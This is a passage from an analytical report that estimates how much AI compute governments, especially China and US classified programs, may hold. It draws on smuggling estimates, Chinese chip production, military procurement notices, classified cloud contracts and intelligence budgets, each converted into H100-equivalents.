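The smuggling interval is 1.3 million H100e wide, 65 times the 20,000 H100s that could carry out a frontier-scale training run. A government could have bought several clusters of that size through the same channels without noticeably changing the estimate.

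Secret government purchases might be even harder to detect than smuggling. Prosecutors pursue smugglers because they break US law, and journalists can find gray-market dealers because the dealers have to find customers. Epoch AI notes that reporters have a harder time uncovering schemes that buyers arrange themselves. A government that buys domestically through a contractor may not have to break any law or deal with a reseller, so finding no sign of such purchases is very weak evidence that none took place.

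Large orders attract attention. One broker arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company, big enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia. A secret buyer would need to split up its orders or have a plausible site to show the inspectors.

### Chips made in China

Chips from Chinese designers never appear in Nvidia's revenue, so they need a separate count. Huawei, with its Ascend chips, is the largest of these designers. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by comparing outside analysts' figures. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 Ascends and the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

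Epoch AI settled on 800,000, partly because SemiAnalysis had published much more detail than the others. It converted that to 530,000 H100e, in addition to 180,000 for 2024.

Cambricon, a smaller designer listed on the Shanghai stock market, publishes much better data. Its annual report shows that it sold 117,436 chips in 2025, including some small, cheap ones for devices outside data centers. Epoch AI divides the revenue from these small chips by their estimated price of 471 yuan to get about 7,200 chips, which leaves about 110,000 AI accelerators. Each counts as about 0.26 H100e, so Cambricon added only about 29,000 H100e that year.

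Uncertainty about chip performance is another source of error. Published figures for Huawei's 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. The newer 910C counts as about 0.77 H100e on paper, but CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found it performs 60 percent as well as an H100.

Forecasts for 2026 are even further apart. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e. US officials concluded that Huawei could make several million 910Cs, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by the market research firm TrendForce. Three million 910Cs would be about 2.3 million H100e, and an upper bound should allow for at least that many.

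### How much AI compute China has

ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's total AI compute, by different writers who didn't compare notes until they had finished. The first adds up the supply:

| Source | H100e, median |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 |
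| Total | 2.8 million |

The 90% interval for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million. Much of the uncertainty comes from rented chips. All four major American cloud companies declined to tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese firms.

The other estimate starts from demand. ChinaTalk added up the computing needed for chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and training, and concluded that China would need at least 558,000 H100e to do all of it. Many chips are idle or not yet installed, so the writer assumed that only 20 percent of the fleet is working at any moment:

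558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The totals match almost exactly, but this is weak evidence that either is right. The 20 percent is the middle of a range the writer drew from conversations and other people's estimates. At 10 percent the answer would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. The two estimates may also not measure the same thing. The 20 percent allows for chips that China has bought but not installed, while over a third of the supply total is chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

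Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's supply estimate is about 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled, roughly a third of China's total, which implies a similar total. The two estimates aren't independent, because ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data for Nvidia and Huawei.

A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed out a possible outside check. In a speech, a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second) at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100e if the operations are 16-bit, or 0.8 million if they are 8-bit, because an H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast. An official count might leave out smuggled or military chips.

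None of these estimates isolates military use. The demand estimate puts surveillance, military-related and industrial AI together at 45,000 H100e of continuous work. The writer notes that military AI "leaves essentially no public trace" and had less confidence in this number than in any other.

### What military purchase notices show

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes many of its bid requests and contract awards, and researchers have searched them for AI chips several times. *Silicon Twist*, a paper from Georgetown University's research center CSET, examined 66,000 purchase records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips. Nearly all the chips were American designs, and CSET found no contracts for Chinese ones.

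WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them name a specific chip model, with Nvidia's A100 appearing in 177 records and the H100 in 58. The buyers include the Rocket Force, the Cyberspace Force and military universities.

Most of the known purchases are small. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a military laboratory's request for 16 H100s in May 2025. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that contracts awarded to Nvidia's Chinese partners by military-linked or US-sanctioned buyers averaged about 1.7 million yuan ($250,000), less than the price of one eight-chip H800 server, which was about 2 million yuan.

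The largest contract WireScreen found was for a 474-node cluster at the National University of Defense Technology, worth about $55 million. Even if all of it had been spent on chips, at the Supermicro price of $18,000 per H100e, it would have bought about 3,000 H100e. For a rough sense of scale, 540 contracts of $250,000 would total $135 million, enough for 7,500 H100e at the same price.

Published procurement requests can't set an upper bound on how many AI chips China's military has, so they don't show that it has only a few thousand. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests, none of them classified. The military published them to attract companies that hadn't worked with it before, and many were for small, experimental projects. It would probably order a large secret data center from an established contractor through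 a classified order.

Chips can be easy to miss even in the published notices. Some buyers asked for servers from Chinese brands with Nvidia chips inside, so the contract may look like a purchase of Chinese hardware. Other buyers rent GPU time instead of buying chips. The PLA's logistics force, for example, signed a contract for about $2.8 million of GPU time with Paratera, a commercial provider that keeps the chips in its own data center.

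The notices aren't a reliable lower bound either. A request shows that a unit wanted chips, and an award shows that a supplier agreed to provide them, but neither proves delivery. WireScreen describes the PLA as "acquiring" the chips, while The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* notes that the same records don't show whether controlled items reached the military. Nvidia dismissed the idea that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" and said China has plenty of domestic chips for military use. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, searches for American chip models will miss most of what the military has.

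The notices McFaul and Bresnick studied can show which PLA units want AI chips, what they want them for and which suppliers they use, but both researchers say the documents can't show the scale of the PLA's use of American chips.

### Chips made to order for a government

A government could also avoid commercial sales by having a chip designed for its own use. No company would report selling such a chip, but someone would still have to manufacture it. Advanced AI chips need logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside them and supplies the data. Advanced packaging then joins the two. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced logic dies and does nearly all of this packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the HBM.

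An analyst can therefore subtract the known users from the total supply of components, as the previous section did for chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the four largest American designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. They used only about 11 percent of the most advanced logic capacity in 2024 and 2025, because phones and computers need the same kind of silicon, so a secret order for logic dies would be easy to miss. An order for packaging or HBM would be easier to spot, since the four designers took 80 to 85 percent of the packaging and, by late 2025, nearly all of the HBM.

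Chinese stockpiling did show up in this data. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new US export controls took effect. That is enough for 875,000 chips with eight stacks each, as in an Nvidia Blackwell. Epoch AI found that HBM with no identified user rose to about 38 percent of world supply that quarter.

A smaller program would not be visible. Suppose a government wanted custom chips equal to 100,000 H100s, with the same 80 gigabytes of memory per H100e. It would need 8 million gigabytes of HBM, which would cost $80 to $160 million at $10 to $20 per gigabyte. The four big designers spent roughly $30 billion on HBM in 2025, so the secret order would be at most about half a percent of that. Epoch AI's estimates are far too imprecise to reveal an order that small.

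The manufacturers' order books would be more informative, though a buyer can keep its name out of those too. TSMC's policy was not to sell to Huawei, but according to the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, Huawei ordered dies for its 910C from TSMC through intermediaries. TSMC's records would therefore have named another customer. Somebody discovered the dies' origin by taking a finished chip apart, but outsiders are unlikely to get hold of a chip that exists only in secret facilities.

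China could also make the whole chip at home, and logic dies would not be much of an obstacle. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, and that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM will be enough for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in 2026. Chinese chip production could still exceed that number, because half of the 1.5 million chips Epoch AI expects from Huawei this year are a model that probably uses slower, more ordinary memory. A military program could use slower memory too.

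## Company-owned hardware that does classified work

A government can rent AI chips in a classified cloud instead of buying them. A company owns the cloud's data centers, and the government approves them for secret work. Amazon opened its first Top Secret cloud region, or group of data centers, in 2014. Amazon and other companies now plan to add large numbers of AI chips to such clouds.

### How a classified cloud works

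Impact Level 6 (IL6) is the Pentagon's category for clouds that hold information classified up to Secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which decides whether a company's cloud is secure enough for military use, publishes the rules in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

Approval takes two steps. First, a military organization sponsors the cloud, an outside assessor checks its security, and DISA decides whether to grant a provisional authorization. Then each organization that wants to use the cloud has to accept the risk for its own system. Top Secret work follows separate rules.

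The company can own the chips, but it can't rent them to ordinary customers at the same time. At IL6 the hardware has to be separate from the company's other infrastructure, in a facility approved for classified work. Users reach it over the military's Secret network or other approved circuits. Federal agencies can share the same machines, separated only by software, so one agency's share of the chips could change from day to day. The total is harder to change, because the company would have to get commercial chips into an approved, isolated facility before using them for Secret work.

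DISA expects the hardware in an IL6 cloud to be "an exact or close copy" of what the company offers commercially. The hardware can be on a military base or in the company's own data center. DISA's guide also describes military clouds that occupy a cage, a room or a few locked cabinets inside a commercial data center, although classified systems may need stronger physical security. The data has to stay in the United States or on military premises unless an official makes an exception, and the company has to give the agency a current list of every place where the data could be.

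Like Amazon, Microsoft provides a cloud for classified work. According to its *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, this Secret cloud has three regions more than 500 miles apart, and cleared US citizens operate it.

Agencies pay for this computing as a service. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), covers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Secret cloud services are a fixed-price line item in the version of the contract from Washington Headquarters Services, a Pentagon support agency. The intelligence agencies have their own contract, C2E, under which the same four companies and IBM compete for orders. Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020) reported that C2E would last 15 years and be worth "tens of billions" of dollars, and that the CIA had never disclosed an exact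 ceiling.

### What the companies have announced

In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the US government. It said this would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, using Nvidia chips and its own Trainiums. GovCloud is for sensitive but unclassified work, as heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies* explains, so some of the new capacity won't be classified, though Amazon didn't say how much.

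In August 2026 Amazon and Nvidia announced a plan for government "AI factories" with 100,000 GPUs. Amazon said the factories would do work classified at "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and above", which presumably means Secret and Top Secret. It didn't name the GPU model or give a completion date. If each GPU counts as 2.53 H100e, like Nvidia's GB200, the total would be about 250,000 H100e, or roughly a seventh of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

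The CoreWeave cloud is at an earlier stage. CoreWeave (2026) announced it in July with the defense contractor Leidos, which will handle the security architecture and deliver the service to agencies. The companies gave no chip count or location. They said the amount of computing would depend on mission requirements and congressional funding, so the chip count may not be decided yet.

There is little public evidence of how much of this hardware exists. Amazon planned to break ground on its $50 billion program in 2026, but MeriTalk reported that the company gave no locations or detailed construction schedule. In mid-2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud division, was still calling the program an "investment initiative", and it doesn't seem to have announced any finished capacity. The cloud for secret nuclear weapons data is further along, and NNSA has authorized it for uses that include advanced computing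 and simulation. This evidence doesn't set a useful lower bound on the number of AI chips, because a classified cloud can run on general-purpose processors.

### Whether Amazon's two figures fit together

The 100,000 GPUs and the 1.3 gigawatts can be compared through power. A GPU of the B300 class, from the latest version of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, needs about 2,258 watts of IT power once its share of the server and network is included:

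100,000 × 2,258 watts ≈ 226 megawatts

That is 17 percent of 1.3 gigawatts. A different GPU model can't explain the gap, because each GPU would have to draw 13 kilowatts to use all the power, more than the rating of an entire server with eight H100s.

Another possibility is that Amazon quoted total power instead of IT power. This would help only a little, even at the average PUE in Uptime Institute's survey:

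| If 1.3 gigawatts is | IT power, megawatts | Share used by 100,000 B300s |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1,300 | 17% |
| Total power at a PUE of 1.2 | 1,083 | 21% |
| Total power at a PUE of 1.52 | 855 | 26% |

Most of the gap must therefore come from other hardware. Some of it will be Trainiums, and some may be general-purpose processors, because Amazon described the capacity as "AI and supercomputing". An unknown part will do unclassified work in GovCloud. The 100,000 GPUs could also be a first phase. They may not even be part of the 1.3 gigawatts, since Amazon didn't mention the $50 billion program when it announced them.

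The $50 billion price suggests that Amazon intends to fill the space with chips. IT power of 1.3 gigawatts would run about 576,000 GPUs at 2,258 watts each. Those GPUs would cost $21 billion at $37,000 each, the middle of the price range for a GB200. That would leave $29 billion for buildings, power equipment and everything else, so $50 billion looks plausible for full data centers but high for empty ones.

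Those 576,000 GPUs, nearly six times the 100,000 that Amazon and Nvidia have announced, would be almost 1.5 million H100e. The announced figure isn't an upper bound on the program, because the companies never said that 100,000 was the most they would install. Even 1.5 million H100e could be too low by the time the sites open if newer chips do more computing per watt. It would also leave out whatever Amazon's classified regions already contain.

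### How renting weakens the records

Classified work on company-owned hardware affects the bound from sales records the most. The ceiling of 4.4 million H100e on untraced Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 leaves out chips rented from known owners such as Amazon. Including them would require adding back every chip that the hyperscalers and CoreWeave own. That would raise the ceiling to about 13 million H100e, which is nearly every chip Nvidia had sold.

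Amazon's purchases wouldn't reveal the classified chips either. Amazon plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, and 100,000 GPUs would be 5 percent of that. The order may also look ordinary, because the classified hardware is a close copy of the commercial kind.

Budgets still contain the spending, but as fees for a service. An agency that buys chips has to pay for them up front. If it rents them, Amazon pays for the chips and the agency pays a little at a time, so one year's budget can provide far more hardware. OpenAI's cloud bill of $16.3 billion, divided by the 1.74 million H100e that its disclosed power implies, gives about $9,400 per H100e. OpenAI had fewer chips earlier in the year, so a full year's rent was really higher, and a classified cloud probably charges more than a commercial one. But the low price is the safe one for an upper bound:

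- $1 billion spent on chips at $25,000 per H100e buys 40,000.
- $1 billion spent on a year's rent at $9,400 per H100e provides about 106,000.

After about two years and eight months, the rent adds up to the purchase price. A bound based on a single year's budget should therefore use the rental price, while one based on many years of spending should use the purchase price.

It is also hard to tell how much of a cloud bill pays for AI. A Pentagon official told MeriTalk in 2025 that orders under JWCC had reached $2.7 billion, with about 50 percent for unclassified work, 30 percent for classified and 10 percent for top secret. Those shares add up to 90 percent. If the missing tenth was also classified, the classified orders came to $1.35 billion. If agencies had spent all of that on AI chips in one year, they could have rented at most about 144,000 H100e for the year at $9,400 each. The true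 number must be much lower, since the orders also pay for ordinary computing and storage and were spread over several years.

This split may become harder to find. In June 2026 the Navy gave each of the four JWCC companies a single order for all of its cloud use, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders*. JWCC covers "all classification levels" (Department of the Navy, 2026), so the value of such an order doesn't show how much of the work is secret or how much is AI.

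Some classified computing doesn't appear as government cloud spending. Amazon is offering intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 if they move their work to its cloud. Computing bought with credits doesn't show up in an agency's budget, so a careful analyst would add the full $1 billion to the agencies' spending. Northrop Grumman is the first company to use Amazon's secret cloud for contractors, and any payment for it is between Northrop and Amazon. The government may eventually cover that cost, but as part of the price of an aircraft or a satellite. Konkel reports that the service should cut the time to set up a classified environment from months to days, which will make it easier for other contractors to follow.

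CoreWeave's arrangement could hide the spending in another way. Leidos is responsible for delivering the service, so the contract may well be in Leidos's name. An analyst would then see a payment to a company that sells many kinds of services and doesn't own the chips.

Renting also makes sites harder to identify. A data center for classified work can look like any other that Amazon owns, and its grid connection would be in the company's name or a developer's. The 226 megawatts needed for 100,000 GPUs isn't unusual for a company installing millions of them. If the classified machines are in one room of a larger building, even a perfect measurement of the building's power only gives an upper limit on classified and unclassified computing combined. A company's cloud on a military base has the opposite problem, because the site looks like the government's but the chips count as the company's.

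### What companies disclose

Company ownership makes some of this computing easier to see. Amazon had commercial reasons to publish a budget, a power figure and a GPU count for its government business. An agency building the same data centers for itself might have published none of them.

Many of the contracts are also public. The Pentagon's daily notices, reproduced in ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*, included a $581 million award to Amazon in January 2026 for the Air Force's Cloud One program. OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026) describes a two-and-a-half-year order for the Missile Defense Agency. The Pentagon can delay details of its awards for up to 90 days, but in this case the public record eventually included the agency, the supplier, the contract and its value to the cent, though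 not the number of chips. The intelligence agencies' orders are much harder to follow.

Amazon's buildings may be getting easier to find too. In October 2026 the company ended its secret agreements with towns that host its data centers, according to *Amazon ends secret data center pacts and pledges $1 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Knowing that Amazon owns a building helps in measuring the building's power, but it doesn't reveal whose work is done there.

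The announcements are more useful as a guide to scale than as evidence of what exists. "Up to $50 billion" sets no minimum, and a company trying to attract government customers has good reason to choose an impressive number. An analyst could use such figures to put a ceiling on all rented classified compute only if every provider disclosed its capacity, because a power figure from Amazon doesn't cover Microsoft's Secret regions. The number of providers will probably grow, since MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon wants JWCC's successor to include more than the current four companies.

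## Budgets: how much hardware the money could buy

A government's budget limits how many AI chips it can use, whether it buys or rents them. The United States keeps most details of its intelligence spending secret but publishes two annual totals, known as toplines. The requests for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, add up to $131.9 billion. That would buy about 3 million H100e if all of it were spent on new AI data centers. Most of the money goes to other things, though, and it is hard to say how much is left for chips.

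### What the two toplines cover

The larger topline is for the National Intelligence Program (NIP), which funds the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the strategic work of other intelligence agencies such as the NSA. The Military Intelligence Program (MIP) pays for intelligence that supports military operations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a program generally belongs in the NIP if it serves more than one department, as satellite imagery does, and in the MIP if it meets a need that only the military has. Some programs have received money from both, and the MIP can pay to expand NIP systems. Adding the toplines together is therefore safer than guessing which one would pay for a particular computer.

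| Fiscal year | NIP, $ billion | MIP, $ billion | Total, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, appropriated | 76.5 | 29.8 | 106.3 |
| 2025, requested | 73.4 | 28.2 | 101.6 |
| 2026, requested | 81.9 | 33.6 | 115.5 |
| 2027, requested | 81.9 | 50.0 | 131.9 |

The 2027 figures come from ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) and from *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*, published by the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). Neither office gave a breakdown, and both said they would release no other classified figures.

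The MIP request grew by $16.4 billion, or 49 percent, in one year, while the NIP request didn't change. That increase is weak evidence of a secret AI program, because the Pentagon's whole request grew almost as fast. The Congressional Research Service calculated that it was 44 percent above the Pentagon's 2026 budget.

### Secret money outside the toplines

The two intelligence budget totals don't cover all classified AI compute. The clearest exception is nuclear weapons research, which Congress funds in a separate bill, so machines such as Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, aren't part of either intelligence program. The price of a weapon can also include the cost of contractors' classified computing.

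The ordinary defense budget has classified lines of its own. Forecast International's *Analyzing the Final FY26 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2026) reports that Congress's 2026 funding for the Air Force included a classified reduction of $4.2 billion. A cut that large implies the Air Force had asked for at least that much classified money. Some of it may belong to the NIP or MIP, because the defense bill also funds the intelligence agencies, but outsiders can't tell how much. An upper bound that leaves out a classified line could be too low, so it is safer to risk counting some money twice, which would only make the bound looser.

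Other budget lines have public totals but classified details. For example, the Pentagon requested $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", but public documents don't show whether any of that is for chips.

For 2027, the Pentagon requested $413.1 billion for procurement and $343.7 billion for research and development. One percent of the combined amount is $7.6 billion, enough to buy 170,000 H100e at the cost per chip estimated below. A ceiling based on the toplines therefore applies only to intelligence programs, and a ceiling for the whole government must also allow for other spending.

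### The open request for AI computing

The Pentagon has also openly requested a very large amount of AI hardware. Press reports in 2026 gave several figures for this request that are easy to mistake for separate programs. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal", while Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* covers a $4.2 billion line called "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure". Other accounts mention $46 billion.

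The spreadsheet attached to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) shows how they fit together. The $46 billion is the total for Sovereign AI Infrastructure, and the two smaller sums are parts of it:

| Part of the request | Who would spend it | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement (the "AI Arsenal") | Office of the Secretary of Defense | 29.5 |
| Procurement | Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) | 4.2 |
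| Operations and maintenance | DISA | 12.3 |
| Total | | 46.0 |

Adding the $29.5 billion or the $4.2 billion to the $46 billion would count the same money twice. The budget line that contains the $29.5 billion also includes $1 billion for a new national security investment fund, so using the whole line would give $30.5 billion.

Much of this hardware would probably be used for classified work. Budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop describe several hardened data centers with SCIF accreditation and an "initial fleet" of GPUs to fill them. The wider program includes computing centers near military commands overseas, computers in shipping containers and some contractor-owned facilities. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the new infrastructure would support AI across the federal government, so some of it may be for unclassified work.

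In the request, the Pentagon also describes its current approach as "fragmented, disconnected" GPU clusters bought as the need arose, which suggests that the military didn't already have a large, centralized stock of AI chips. However, officials asking for $46 billion have a reason to make the existing hardware sound inadequate, and the people who wrote that description may not know about every secret program.

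### What Congress had approved by December 2026

None of the $46 billion had been approved by early December 2026, and most of it looked unlikely to be.

The Pentagon's AI infrastructure request depends entirely on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending bills with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Pentagon asked for $1.1 trillion in ordinary annual funding and another $350 billion through reconciliation. Defence Blog found no ordinary funding for the $4.2 billion line, and no funding of any kind for it in 2025 or 2026.

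By August, three of the four congressional defense committees had released drafts that matched the $1.1 trillion, but none addressed the $350 billion, according to Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 Spending Plans* (2026). The House had passed a budget plan in July with only $60 billion of reconciliation money for defense and $13 billion for intelligence, as CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* reports. That money would have had to cover drones, missile defense and munitions as well as AI.

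Ordinary funding was also late. Heckman (2026) reported in *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill* that a stopgap would fund the government through December 11. The Pentagon generally can't start new programs under a stopgap, and stopgaps don't extend programs that Congress funded through reconciliation.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last of its 2027 spending bills on November 16. The committee moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into ordinary funding, according to the summary in its *Defense, 2027*. About $59 billion of that seems to be for munitions, missile defense, F-35 fighters and drones, which leaves roughly $10 billion for everything else. Even if all $10 billion were for AI infrastructure, it would be less than a quarter of what the Pentagon wanted.

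A week later, Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defense spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" to pass a reconciliation bill (Beinart 2026, *Coons*).

The $46 billion is therefore evidence of what the Pentagon wants and doesn't belong in an estimate of the hardware that existed in December 2026.

### From dollars to chips

A budget gives an upper bound on computing through a simple formula:

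H100e ≤ budget × largest share spent on AI hardware ÷ lowest full cost per H100e

The full cost includes buildings, power equipment, cooling and networks as well as chips. Amazon's plan for government data centers provides a benchmark, because $50 billion for 1.3 gigawatts works out to about $38.5 billion per gigawatt. At 864 H100e per megawatt, a ratio that the next section explains, the cost is

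$38.5 million per megawatt ÷ 864 H100e per megawatt ≈ $44,500 per H100e

The two intelligence toplines would then pay for

$131.9 billion ÷ $38.5 billion per gigawatt ≈ 3.4 gigawatts

or about 3 million H100e. That is 15 percent of all the AI computing power that the big chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. A tenth of the toplines, $13.2 billion, would buy about 300,000 H100e.

At the same cost, the $33.7 billion of procurement money in the Pentagon's open request would buy about 760,000 H100e if all of it went to new AI data centers. The $10 billion that might be left in the Senate draft would buy 225,000.

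### Testing the cost

The benchmark has some weaknesses. Amazon said it would spend "up to" $50 billion, so the true cost per gigawatt could be lower. The money also covers supercomputing that may not use AI chips. And a government that already has a suitable building doesn't have to pay for a new one.

Other prices from earlier in this report give very different answers:

| What the money buys | Cost per H100e | H100e for $131.9 billion | H100e for a tenth |
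|---|---|---|---|
| New data centers, at Amazon's cost and 864 H100e per megawatt | $44,500 | 3.0 million | 300,000 |
| New data centers, at Amazon's cost and filled with B300-class GPUs | $34,300 | 3.8 million | 380,000 |
| H100 chips alone | $25,000 | 5.3 million | 530,000 |
| Servers, at the price in the Supermicro smuggling case | $18,000 | 7.3 million | 730,000 |
| GB200 chips alone, at the low end of their price range | $13,000 | 10.1 million | 1.0 million |
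| One year's rent, at OpenAI's average | $9,400 | 14.0 million | 1.4 million |

The second row comes from the earlier calculation that 1.3 gigawatts could run 576,000 B300s, or almost 1.5 million H100e. These newer GPUs do more computing per megawatt, so the same $50 billion buys more computing.

The $25,000 price for an H100 is no longer a cautious assumption, as it seemed to be when the H100 was the main chip on sale. A GB200 costs more than an H100 but counts as 2.53 of them, so its price per H100e is about half as high. Later chips will probably cost even less per unit of computing, and a bound on what the 2027 budget could buy should allow for that.

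The 300,000 figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a tenth of the toplines could buy if the agencies had to build everything from scratch. It isn't a strict upper bound, because an agency with spare space and power could spend the same money on servers alone and get more than twice as much hardware. It still couldn't get the full million in the GB200 row, because chips need servers to run in.

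Renting gives the highest number, 1.4 million H100e of classified hardware, but that is nearly as much as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Some company would have had to install it in accredited buildings, and companies have so far announced plans for much less. The rental price is still the safe one to use for a one-year bound.

### How much could go to AI hardware

The share is the largest source of uncertainty. Raising it from 10 to 20 percent doubles the estimate, and the government publishes nothing that would show which figure is closer to the truth.

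The best evidence is old. In August 2013 the *Washington Post* published parts of that year's secret NIP request, which the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The total was $52.6 billion. The table below divides it among the agencies and applies the same shares to the 2027 request:

| Agency | 2013 request, $ billion | Share | Same share of $81.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | 14.7 | 28% | 22.9 |
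| NSA | 10.8 | 21% | 16.8 |
| National Reconnaissance Office (spy satellites) | 10.3 | 20% | 16.0 |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (maps and imagery) | 4.9 | 9% | 7.6 |
| All others | 11.9 | 23% | 18.5 |

The agencies' shares may well have changed since then, but the breakdown shows how spread out the money is. The NSA, which breaks codes and intercepts communications, is the agency most people would expect to own large computers. If it still gets 21 percent of the NIP and spent its entire budget, including the money for staff, on AI data centers, it would get about 380,000 H100e in a year.

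The leaked documents put the workforce at about 107,000 people. At an assumed $150,000 each for pay, benefits and overhead, which is probably low, staff would have cost $16 billion, or 30 percent of the budget. Satellites took another large part, but some of the National Reconnaissance Office's money may have gone to computers, because an agency that collects images also needs to process them.

This kind of subtraction can get the largest possible share down to perhaps 60 percent, which still allows 1.8 million H100e a year at full cost. To go lower, an analyst has to argue that agencies wouldn't stop most of their existing work to buy chips. This claim about agencies' behavior is surely true, but the published totals can't prove it.

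Past spending suggests a much lower share. The NSA's computing contract with HPE is worth $2 billion over ten years. That averages $200 million a year, about 1 percent of the agency's estimated budget. The intelligence agencies' main cloud contract, C2E, is supposed to be worth "tens of billions" over 15 years. At $50 billion, it would average $3.3 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of the 2027 toplines, and much of it would pay for ordinary computing and storage. Agencies have other contracts that outsiders don't know about, but spending a tenth of the toplines on AI hardware alone would be several times what the known contracts suggest.

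Congress's 2025 reconciliation law provided over $150 billion for defense. CFR's *Will Trump's Big Beautiful Defense Spending Last* lists AI and autonomy among the law's priorities, with at least $250 million for one of the items. At full cost, $250 million would buy about 5,600 H100e. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress assigned some of the money to broad purposes instead of specific accounts, so the law is a poor record of spending.

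Growth in the toplines shows roughly how much AI hardware the agencies could have added without cutting anything else. The 2026 request was $9.2 billion higher than the 2024 budget, enough for about 210,000 H100e if all the new money went to AI hardware. The further increase requested for 2027 would buy another 370,000. These figures aren't upper bounds, because an agency could also cancel a satellite and spend the savings on GPUs.

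Past patterns are a limited guide because spending can change very quickly. The Pentagon's $46 billion request equals 35 percent of the two toplines and is for a program that didn't exist a year earlier. The Pentagon published that number, but an intelligence agency with a similar plan might request the money in a classified annex, and outsiders would see only a higher topline.

A 10 percent share is therefore a judgment. It is generous compared with the known contracts and low compared with the Pentagon's current ambitions.

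### Several years of money

Chips last for several years, so one year's budget doesn't limit the total stock. The toplines for 2024 through 2026 add up to $323.4 billion, using requested amounts for 2025 and 2026. A tenth of that would buy about 730,000 H100e at $44,500 each, or 1.8 million at the Supermicro server price. A strict bound would also include 2023, when H100s were already on sale.

These calculations use current costs for the whole period. Computing cost more in 2024, so the real total would have been lower than calculated, which makes the simplification safe for an upper bound.

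A bound for December 2026 shouldn't include the 2027 request, because fiscal 2027 was only two months old and the stopgap kept spending at roughly the 2026 level. Some of the stopgap money could have gone to existing programs that buy chips, but two months at that rate would add little.

A budget request can take years to become a working machine. Congress has to approve the money, and usually does so late. According to CSIS, the Pentagon has started 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 under a stopgap or a shutdown. The agency then has to sign contracts, which budget officials call obligating the money. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the Pentagon had obligated only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after the law passed. After that, the supplier has to deliver the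 chips, and somebody has to build a place to put them.

As with chips in warehouses, a cautious analyst has to assume that none of these delays happened, because a well-prepared agency could have a building ready and sign its contracts on the first day. But the delays are a good reason to expect the true stock to be well below the ceiling, especially when budgets are growing so fast that much of the money is recent.

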